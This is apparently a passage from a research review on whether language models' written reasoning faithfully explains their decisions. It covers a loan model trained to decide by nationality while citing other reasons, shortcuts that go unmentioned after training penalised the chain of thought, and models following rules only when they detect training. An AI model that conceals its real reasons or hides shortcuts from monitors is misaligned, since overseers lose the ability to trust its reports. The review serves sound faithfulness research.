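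The acknowledgement rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every answer with a planted sentence. These would include answers where the name was still on the list, and a model that did list Einstein has nothing to acknowledge. If we leave out those answers and assume that none of them counted as an acknowledgement, DeepSeek-R1's rate rises from 35% to about 63% for plausible reasons, but only to about 7% for absurd ones.

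The planted sentences also combine a reason with an instruction, and the instruction seems to have had most of the effect. Qwen3-235B's omission rate was almost the same whether the planted reason was hatred of humans or a sensible-sounding concern. DeepSeek-R1 complied more often with the absurd version, perhaps because its wording was more forceful. So a model can follow the conclusion in its text while the reason given for it makes little difference. A leftover percentage raises the same possibility for the exchange between Qwen and its backbone.

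A planted thought about gambles should therefore contain a reason but no conclusion. "People in this experiment strongly dislike uncertainty" would work if the model has to infer what this implies for each pair of options. If the prediction depends on the reason, the thought should raise the predicted share of people choosing the $27, raise it less when the other option is only mildly uncertain, and have little effect when both options are equally uncertain.

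## Factors that change a choice but are not mentioned

Deleting or planting a thought shows how the text affects a prediction, but some influences may never appear in the text. An input feature that changes the decision but isn't among the stated reasons is an unmentioned factor. For example, the order of the options might shift the model's estimates even though the model never writes about the order. GPT-4.1 would then have nothing to label, and the catalogue of biases would look complete even though it omits the effect. Deleting sentences one at a time would not reveal it either. To find an unmentioned factor, a researcher has to change the input, for instance by swapping the two options, and see whether the prediction changes.

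### Loan decisions based on nationality

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) set up a case where they knew the deciding factor in advance. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the same starting model as in the gambling study, with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The prompt described the model as a loan officer judging whether an applicant was likely to repay $5,000. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Income and expenses were usually within about $1,000 of each other, so the finances rarely determined the answer.

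In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model earned 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to 1 more for the right format and a valid answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasons. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

The model never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where it repeated the applicant's details. In one example, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. When the applicant was Canadian, the model wrote that the small deficit was no major concern and approved the loan. When the same applicant was American, it wrote that the deficit could indicate financial strain and rejected the loan.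 A labeller reading these texts might list "income deficit", "stable job" and "close to retirement", which all describe the text correctly but are not the rule behind the decisions.

This is a harsher test than the gambling task in some ways. The prompt asked about likely repayment but the reward depended on something else, whereas the gambling prompt and reward both concern what people choose. Chat models have also usually been trained to avoid judging people by nationality, while nothing discourages them from mentioning the certainty effect. Arditi and colleagues multiplied the penalty for departing from the backbone by 0.04, compared with 0.0001 in Zhu and colleagues' study, so the text could change less. Arditi and colleagues tested only one model, and they call their study preliminary and below the standard of a publication.

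They also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned nearly all of them, and again its stated reasons changed much less than its decisions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each text used the deciding attribute as a reason. This became more common for some rules and less common for others, and the direction depended on how the backbone had reasoned before training. The researchers measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

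φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of correct and wrong attempts that used the attribute, and c and d are the numbers of correct and wrong attempts that didn't. If 20 of the 60 attempts that used the attribute were correct, and 20 of the 40 that didn't were correct, then φ = (400 − 800) / 2,400 ≈ −0.17. Training tended to make the model use the attribute as a stated reason less often when φ was negative and more often when it was positive. The backbone hardly ever gave nationality as a reason, so training had little to strengthen. Training would have nothing to strengthen if the gambling model never wrote about a bias, even if the network had learned to predict that bias's effects.

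The rule about net income shows another way labels can mislead. When the rule was to approve only people who spent more than they earned, the model wrote that a surplus was too small to support a loan, or that a deficit was too small to matter. GPT-4o-mini counted net income as a stated reason, and net income did decide the case. But the model never stated the rule it was following, and the inconsistency is visible only across several applications. GPT-4.1 labelled the gambling thoughts one at a time, so it would miss this kind of inconsistency too. One check would be to compare the gambling problems where the model calls the expected values "close" with those where it calls one "clearly higher", and see whether the gap is smaller in the first group.

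### The text carries the decision without explaining it

The loan model's recommendation depended on what it wrote, even though it never gave its real reason. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning, and had the model make its recommendation again. In two follow-up tests, they also let the model write more before answering.

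| Old reasoning that the model received | Could it write more? | Recommendation unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | no | about 85% |
| All of it | yes | 75% |
| First half | yes | about 37% |

Without any of the old reasoning, almost every recommendation would have changed, since the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. So most of nationality's influence passed through text that didn't mention it.

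This resembles the exchange between Qwen and its backbone, and it has the same weakness. Many of the loan texts end with a verdict, such as "likely to repay on time", which the model only has to turn into "approve". One reader of the study suggested that the model had already decided from the nationality before it wrote anything. The text would then record the decision, and the model could use that record more easily than the single word in the application that gives the nationality. In the last row of the table, even the first half of the text kept some recommendations from changing, which suggests that the decision isn't recorded only in the final sentence.

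For the gambles, swapping whole texts could therefore have a large effect even if the stated reasons are wrong. The backbone might predict better with the trained model's text because remarks such as "many people will still want the guaranteed amount" tend to appear when the share is low, whatever the cause.

### Leftover reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) proposes that much of the text is left over from earlier in training. At first, training makes any text that comes before a correct approval more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing to it. Meanwhile, the network learns to predict the answer directly from nationality. Once it can do so reliably, a text that gives the true reason gets no more reward than one that doesn't, so training does little to change the mix of texts.

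If this is right, the trained model should be able to make the same choices without writing its reasoning first. Arditi tested this for the post by making the loan model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that no longer requested an analysis. The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format.

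That conclusion seems too strong. Random choice would give 50% accuracy, so if the model chose at random whenever it couldn't identify the answer, it identified the answer in about 47% of cases with the first prompt and 63% with the second. The unfamiliar format may explain the remaining cases, but the model may also have needed the text.

The gambling model may also write leftover text, because Zhu and colleagues rewarded it for writing something before its answer but not for being brief. A reader of the post suggested that a length penalty would remove most useless text. The post's author agreed that this would probably work, but thought the model might write nothing on a task as simple as the loans.

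Written reasons left over from training could still be useful to psychologists, even if they don't affect the finished model's predictions. If remarks about loss aversion became more common during training, they probably accompanied better predictions at some point, or appeared in the same texts as something else that did. That would be grounds to test for loss aversion in people.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that training can favour motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a convenient conclusion) even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning. The loan texts look like motivated reasoning. Approving Canadians earned the reward, so arguments for approving them became more likely, and the same deficit could be used to argue for or against approval. The gambling reward allows something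 similar, because it doesn't depend on whether the arguments are sound.

### Searching for unmentioned factors

Nobody knows in advance which factors might be missing from the gambling model's text. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for unmentioned factors, testing seven models on whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. The paper uses "bias" to mean any systematic effect of an input feature on the decision, fair or unfair.

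In the method's first step, a language model reads 30 of the inputs, without the tested model's answers, and suggests factors that might matter, such as gender or the tone of an application. For each factor, it then writes two versions of many inputs, one with more of the factor and one with less. Another language model judges whether the versions differ in anything else, and this check removed 42% of the suggested factors.

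The tested model decides on both versions. Pairs with the same decision twice say nothing about the factor's influence, so the researchers look only at flips, where the model accepts one version and rejects the other. Let D⁺ be the number of flips in favour of the version with more of the factor, and D⁻ the number in favour of the version with less. If the factor made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

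χ² = (D⁺ − D⁻)² / (D⁺ + D⁻)

A large value is unlikely to arise by chance, but testing 50 factors at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. The researchers therefore divide the 5% by the number of factors, so each of 50 factors would have to be significant at the 0.1% level. They test in stages so they can stop early when the evidence is very strong or when a factor has almost no chance of reaching significance.

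Finally, a language model checks how often the tested model mentioned the factor in its reasoning for the flipped decisions. The factor counts as unmentioned only if it was mentioned in at most 30% of them. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as a mention, but merely repeating it from the input does not.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged pairs of loan applications with the same finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. When its decision changed within a pair, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and wrote in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

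The percentages are hard to interpret because, with one response to each version, we can't tell which flips religion caused. Over 2,500 applications, 3.7 points is a surplus of about 92 flips in one direction. The reported p-value, about 9 in 10 million, corresponds to a χ² of about 24, which implies roughly 350 flips in all, about 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 in favour of majority ones. Some of these probably had nothing to do with religion, since a model can change its decision on a borderline application just because the wording changed. Claude could hardly cite religion as the reason for those. On the extreme assumption that religion caused only the surplus of 92, and that all of the roughly 43 mentions fell among them, Claude would have acknowledged its influence nearly half the time.

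The effects in the main tables are small, from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and a third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Arcuschin and colleagues consider these sizes lower bounds, because their strict tests suppress borderline cases. Even a shift of a few points would matter for a model that makes many thousands of decisions.

Models also mentioned many of the factors that the search considered. The other six models cited religion too often for it to count as unmentioned in their loan decisions. In all, the main tables contain 51 effects that went unmentioned and 40 cases that the researchers excluded because the model had mentioned the factor. In another 91 cases, the factor either had no significant effect or never came up in the search for that model. (One caption puts the mentioned cases at 83% of those without a listed effect, but the printed entries give 31%.)

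However, a model can mention a factor without admitting that it affected the choice. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' likely backgrounds, and in loan decisions it called them irrelevant. The search excludes factors mentioned this way, even if they affected the decision. The same problem arises when GPT-4.1 dismisses loss aversion in a thought about gambling.

To test the search, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants. The search found 85% of these planted biases and correctly excluded all of those the model stated openly. Its judgements of whether a factor was mentioned matched the human consensus on 84 of 100 samples, with a kappa of 0.67. Most of its errors were marking a factor as mentioned when people judged that it wasn't. The search can't find a bias that the first language model doesn't suggest.

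This method would suit the gambling model. Its outcome is a percentage, so researchers could average the change in the prediction instead of waiting for a decision to flip. Swapping the order of the options is easy because it changes nothing else. Testing the size of the largest prize is harder. If researchers double the $92 prize to $184 and halve its chance to 0.05, it still contributes $9.20 to the expected value. But the chance of winning $25 rises to 0.95, which raises its contribution from $22.50 to $23.75. The researchers would have to lower the $25 slightly to compensate, then check that this small change doesn't affect the prediction.

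### Is an omission a false explanation?

In earlier tests, researchers planted the factor themselves, as a hint. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by giving a model sample questions whose correct answer was always the same option. They found that the model's reasoning often didn't mention the hint that had swayed it. Anthropic repeated such tests on models trained for long reasoning in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

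Newer models seem to acknowledge hints more often. The 12 in Young's study did so in 70% to 83% of cases, but the hints and judges differed from Anthropic's, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the models.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual conclusion from such tests. Their title is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, where Barez and colleagues warned earlier that year against relying on written reasoning without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any text must leave out most of what happens in a network, so one that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete but still right about everything it does mention.

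They tested this by having models answer each question 128 times. If the text omits the hint only for reasons of space or emphasis, some attempts should mention it. They kept the attempts that switched to the hinted answer and estimated the probability that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that switched, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B came close to 90% at 16 attempts, while two other small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in the pattern of marked answers, more attempts made little difference for the small models. Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained to reason, improved with more attempts for all three kinds of hint.

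Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness. But the formula rises with k whenever any attempt mentions the hint. If every attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. So we might see Gemma's result if seven out of eight texts left the hint out. The flat results for the other hints could just mean that the chance per attempt was close to zero. Sampling many texts for each problem would help anyone compiling a catalogue, but it would not have exposed the loan model's rule, which did not appear as a reason in any of its texts.

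They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question x and reasoning c, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning written with the hint raises it to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. In this example, more of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even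 though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning was not purely a post-hoc explanation.

That seems right, but the loan model would pass the same test. Most of the influence of nationality came through its text, even though the stated reason was a $1,090 deficit. Replacing the text with three dots, another test they used, also shows only whether the text matters to the answer. Some texts that omitted the hint passed this test, in one case 60% of them.

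The loan study suggests a better way to separate incomplete explanations from false ones, which is to change the unmentioned factor and see whether the stated reasons keep their meaning. If the gambling model describes the same gap in expected value as "substantial" when the gamble comes first and "modest" when it comes second, its explanation is wrong about how expected value affects the prediction. If the stated comparison stays the same and only the percentage changes, the explanation may be true but incomplete.

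The objection weakens the hint tests as evidence that everything a model writes is unreliable. But its evidence has a weak point. The language model that judged whether texts mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it found were not real, and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and those findings held.

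Leaving out a factor is also more serious in a catalogue than in a single explanation. Someone who reads that a model compared the expected values learns something true, even if the order of the options also mattered. But if a psychologist ranks labels to find out what drives the predictions, the missing factor could be the most important one.

### Penalising or teaching mentions

Training can also change what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with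 shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase also applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A reader who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen them fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was shrinking. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so taking it into account probably caused the drop in mentions.

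*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that later models could partly inherit the habit if developers start their training with such text. Zhu and colleagues avoided this kind of pressure because their reward ignored the content of the reasons. If they had added a penalty for remarks that psychologists consider naive, the model might have stopped writing them but continued to predict in the same way.

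The opposite approach is to teach models to mention what influences them. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to say when it was exploiting a flaw in its reward. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the test cases closely resembled the training cases, so it is unclear how well this behavior generalizes to different cases. They also worry that such training would teach models to name planted hints without making their explanations more accurate in general. Baum warns of a related problem in safety training, where a model that can tell it is being trained may learn to follow the rules only then.

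For the gambles, researchers could start with synthetic choices that follow a known rule, and fine-tune the model on texts that state the rule correctly. Zhong and colleagues did something similar when they trained some of their small models to give true reasons. Researchers could then train the model on choices that follow a new kind of rule, such as one based on the order of the options, and test whether it states that rule too. The test should include choices where order has no effect, because a model that has learned to list every possible factor would mention order there too.

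## Whether a model's reported weights match the weights in its choices

When the gambling model writes that some people will want the guaranteed $27, it gives no number for how much this matters, so the remark is hard to prove wrong. A researcher can get something more testable by asking the model directly how heavily it counts each attribute of the options. The researcher can then compare the answer with decision weights, which measure how strongly each attribute pushes a choice and come from many of the model's actual choices. (They are not the weights that prospect theory gives to probabilities.)

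### A hundred characters with random tastes

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) compared reported weights with the weights in choices for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers invented 100 characters with names such as Macbeth and Jason Bourne. Each character always chose between two items of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth, that differed in five attributes. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. For each item, they rescaled the attributes to comparable units, multiplied each by its weight and added up the results. The character chose the item with the higher total.

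In one of their sample prompts, Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. The options below come from that prompt, but the weights and the range used to rescale each attribute are invented.

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | (A − B) ÷ range | Weight | Points for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.70 | 40 | −28 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 0.15 | 60 | +9 |
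| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | −20 | −8 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 0.40 | 75 | +30 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | 0.20 | −50 | −10 |
| Total | | | | | −7 |

The total is negative, so he chooses B, even though the attribute with the largest weight favours A. This Jason Bourne also likes noise and dislikes good filtration. Random weights often produce odd tastes like these, so a model can't infer them from common sense.

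Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights it was using by logistic regression. This method looks for the numbers b₀ to b₅ that best account for the choices when

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅))

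Here d₁ to d₅ are rescaled differences like those in the table, b₁ to b₅ are the decision weights, and b₀ accounts for any general preference for option A. The estimated weights correlated with the original random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the characters' tastes fairly well.

To collect the reports, the researchers gave each model ten more choices per character and told it to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating its decision. They asked each question in a separate context so that the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices.

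| Reports compared with the weights in the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, before any of this training | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The correlation between GPT-4o's reported and actual weights was .54 before the further training and .74 afterwards. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line prediction from the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights at first and about 55% after the training. If both sets of weights were roughly bell-shaped around zero, a report would get the direction of an attribute's influence right about two times in three at .54 and three times in four at .74. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the regression, because 50 choices can't determine five weights exactly. The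 highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for human reports is about .80.

In the further training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the groups. The models had already learned all 100 characters' tastes from the characters' choices, so the improvement on the test group came from more accurate reporting.

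A third experiment used 100 new characters whose choices the models had never seen, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about what each character would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports about the old characters raised the correlation between reported weights and the weights in the models' choices for the new characters from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o, and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 21% of the variation in those weights before this training and about 50% after it.

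This is encouraging, because the weights of interest in most models are ones that nobody deliberately put there. But common sense can help a model report these weights. If a model assumes that Jean Valjean wants cheap and filling cereal, its choices will follow that assumption, and any other model could guess that he wants this. Asking a different model to report GPT-4o's weights would show how much of the .71 depends on knowledge that only GPT-4o has.

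### From characters to gambles

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on a character's choices may have made the matching reports more likely without introspection. The models also reported weights for named characters, not themselves, though this makes the task more like the gambling task, where the model predicts other people's choices.

A bigger difference is that these models did not write reasons before choosing, and they were trained on the choices with supervised fine-tuning. The experiments show that a model can report its weights when asked, but not that a model trained by reinforcement learning will mention those weights in its chain of thought.

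Researchers could test the gambling model in much the same way. They would ask it how much weight it gives to the difference in expected value, a guaranteed amount, the largest prize and the order of the options, then estimate the influence of each from the model's predictions on many problems. The test would expose an unmentioned factor if the order clearly influenced the predictions but had a reported weight of zero.

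Plunkett and colleagues built on work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models earlier in 2025 to be either risk seeking or risk averse. The models could describe their new attitude to risk, although nothing in the prompt revealed it. *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals* reports similar results. A model fine-tuned on examples of risky choices could describe its policy as "I take risky options", and models that had learned different policies for different characters could report each one.

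These reports are accurate, but they are easy to get right because there are only two directions to choose from. They also describe choices without explaining them, as the term "risk averse" does.

### Knowledge of oneself and knowledge in general

Models without special training also give partly accurate reports. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models from four families choose between two drugs, policies or software systems and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. In 61% of cases, the model named the attribute that contributed most to the regression's prediction. Agreement ranged from 37% when GPT-5-nano chose between software systems and reasoned little, to 85% when GPT-5-mini chose between policies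 and reasoned more.

The average is less impressive than it looks, because a sensible answer has to be an attribute on which the chosen option is better, and there were never more than three of those and often only one. If Freedman and Toni drew the levels evenly, a model that picked one of these attributes at random would have agreed with the regression at least about 48% of the time. The models beat that minimum, but perhaps not by much.

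A model can also seem to know itself when it only knows how such models usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models then predicted their own rates in different conditions. Their predictions correlated with the actual rates at .04 when they saw only a description of the situation, and at .24 when they saw the exact test questions. The correlation was higher, at .28, when the models answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and it was .35 when the prediction for each model was the average of what other models predicted about themselves. The most advanced models were no better at predicting their own behaviour.

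This objection largely does not apply to the first two experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, because the weights were random and general knowledge could not help the models report them. The models had also just been trained on the choices they were reporting. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

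When asked what drives its predictions, the gambling model might similarly repeat textbook psychology. For example, its answer might mention the certainty effect because psychologists do. Asking another language model the same question about the gambling model would provide a baseline.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people describe, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the two in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash by asking the models about general principles and then presenting specific scenarios. On questions about risk, the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it averaged 47 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini.

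But some of the gaps in their study may come from the questions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the scenario the model chooses as an attractive man called Peter. A model could consistently answer that most people care more about looks and that Peter would choose the richer woman. Asking the gambling model about its own attitude to risk would repeat this mistake.

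### Fitted parameters as a check on "loss aversion"

Many labels in the gambling study are terms from prospect theory, so another possible check is to fit the theory's formulas to the model's predictions. If "loss aversion" describes those predictions, the fitted λ should be above 1. That value is only informative if the fit works, and recent attempts to fit the theory to models' own choices between gambles show that it can easily fail.

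Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each. They considered a fit reliable if its average error in predicting the observed choice shares was at most 20 percentage points and it scored at least .10 on a measure of improvement over random guessing, where 0 means no improvement.

| Model | Fitted λ | Average miss (points) | Improvement over guessing | Reliable by their standard |
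|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 33 | .09 | no |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 16 | .13 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 5 | .12 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 26 | .07 | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 16 | .23 | yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 12 | .21 | yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 13 | .23 | yes |

The gambling study uses Qwen2.5-7B as its backbone. The fit for this model misses by only 5 points but barely improves on guessing, which suggests that the model's choices were mostly close to fifty-fifty. Such choices contain little information about λ, so the estimate of 0.01 would be weak evidence that the model gives almost no weight to losing money. The estimates also shifted when Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", even though they had matched the phrases to how each model interpreted them.

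Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, got 0.80 for the same Qwen model. They tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. For GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller reasoning models, the standard fit gave a λ of 1,000, which, taken literally, means a loss counts a thousand times as much as an equal gain.

In fact, 1,000 is the highest value that the fitting program allowed. None of the gambles could both win and lose money, so no choice ever set a gain against a loss. When both options involve only losses, λ multiplies the value of each. The predicted probability of choosing A is

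P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(A) − u(B)))

where u is an option's value and β measures how decisively the model goes for the better one. Since λ multiplies both values, it multiplies the difference between them, and only the product of β and λ affects the prediction. Halving β and doubling λ changes nothing. The gambles with gains provide some information about β, but then λ mostly reflects how much more consistently a model chooses among losses than among gains.

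One of the pairs offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. The gamble's expected value is worse by $500, which the fitting procedure divides by the largest payoff to get 0.1. For a model that chooses by expected value, with β at 100 and λ at 1, the predicted probability of choosing the gamble is 1 / (1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.005%. With λ at 1,000, it is practically zero. If the model never takes the gamble, both values of λ fit almost perfectly, so the program can raise λ to its limit without worsening the fit. The value of 1,000 probably reflects very consistent choices.

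The standard fit gave the human participants a λ of 66. Ge and colleagues preferred another version of the theory, which drops λ and has separate values of β for gains and losses. They treat a higher β for losses than for gains as a sign of loss aversion. In this version, the same people had a β of 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so they chose almost at random between losses. The two versions fitted about equally well, but people look extremely loss averse in the first and nearly indifferent to the size of a loss in the second. When the gambles appeared as lists of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, the standard fit gave people a λ of 0.89, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 1,000 to 1.20.

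Measuring loss aversion in the gambling model would require options that can either win or lose money. For example, a researcher could ask the model to predict how many people would accept a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10, then raise the loss step by step and see how fast the prediction falls. The model should write its usual reasoning each time, because Ge and colleagues found that just asking for an explanation changed many models' choices.

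A well-measured λ near 1 would be strong evidence that remarks about loss aversion don't describe the model's predictions. A λ of 2 would only weakly support those remarks, because the model learned to reproduce human choices. If the people in the data were loss averse, its predictions will look loss averse too, however the network calculates them.

### Explanations that help predict other answers

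The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a test that doesn't require the model to give any numbers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model decides that a patient does not have heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, an observer would expect changing the age to affect the model's decision more than changing the blood pressure.

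In their experiment, a second language model acted as the observer. It saw a question and the first model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a similar question, which differed in at most two features. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

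For Qwen3-32B, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. This is a gain of 10.26 points out of a possible 28.82, so the NSG is 35.6%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

This is a good result for explanations that nobody had trained to pass the test. The test also works on recent models that no longer fall for planted hints, so the older hint tests are uninformative about those models. But the gain varied widely by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

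On 6% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations egregiously unfaithful, which seems a little harsh because their definition also covers cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

To test how much of the benefit comes from self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 2 to 3 points in the other families. Models' own explanations therefore help somewhat more, but a plausible explanation from another model provides about nine tenths of the benefit. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues add that the extra benefit need not come from introspection, since a model may have learned facts about itself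 in training.

The result is also less directly relevant to the gambling model for two reasons. In the Qwen 3 family, the chain of thought helped observers less than the explanation written for the user, perhaps because the chain of thought was about five times as long. And an explanation can pass the test even if it had no effect on the answer. Mayne and colleagues accept this because they expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

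The test would still be easy to adapt to gambles. An observer would read the model's reasoning about the sure $27 and the gamble, then predict its estimate after the $92 prize drops to $60. With percentages, the gain could be

1 − (average miss with the reasoning / average miss without it)

If the observer's predictions are off by 10 points without the reasoning and 7 points with it, the gain is 0.3, the fraction by which the error fell. Another observer could receive only GPT-4.1's labels for the reasoning, such as "expected value, risk aversion". If these labels helped no more than labels from a different problem, then reducing the text to entries in the catalogue of biases would have removed whatever was useful in it.

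### Training for predictability

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns a test of this kind into a training method. An observer reads the model's reasoning for one question and predicts the model's answer to a related one. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the observer predicts correctly. Training then makes the new version more likely and the misleading one less likely.

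The method worked well when the related question was the original question with a planted cue, such as the user's opinion, removed. Hase and Potts scored it by combining how often the observer recognised that a cue had changed the answer with how often it avoided false alarms. This score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the observer recognised 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards. In an example about eating a husband's last donut, the trained model wrote that it would change its verdict to match the user's view.

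The gains were much smaller, about 2 points, when the related questions varied more freely. On two of the four sets, an observer who saw only the original answer improved as well, so the improvement came from the answers and not the reasoning. Gains also did not transfer between the two kinds of question. Even among planted cues, training helped little when a cue pointed away from an answer instead of toward one.

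A pair of gambles with different payoffs is more like the freely varied questions, so this training might not do much for the gambling model's reasons. The model might also learn to predict a fixed 70% for whichever option had the higher expected value. Its reasoning would then be an excellent guide to its other predictions, but those predictions would follow human choices less closely. Researchers who tried this training would have to keep rewarding accuracy and check that the observer's gain came from the text.

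## Whether the named biases can be found inside the network

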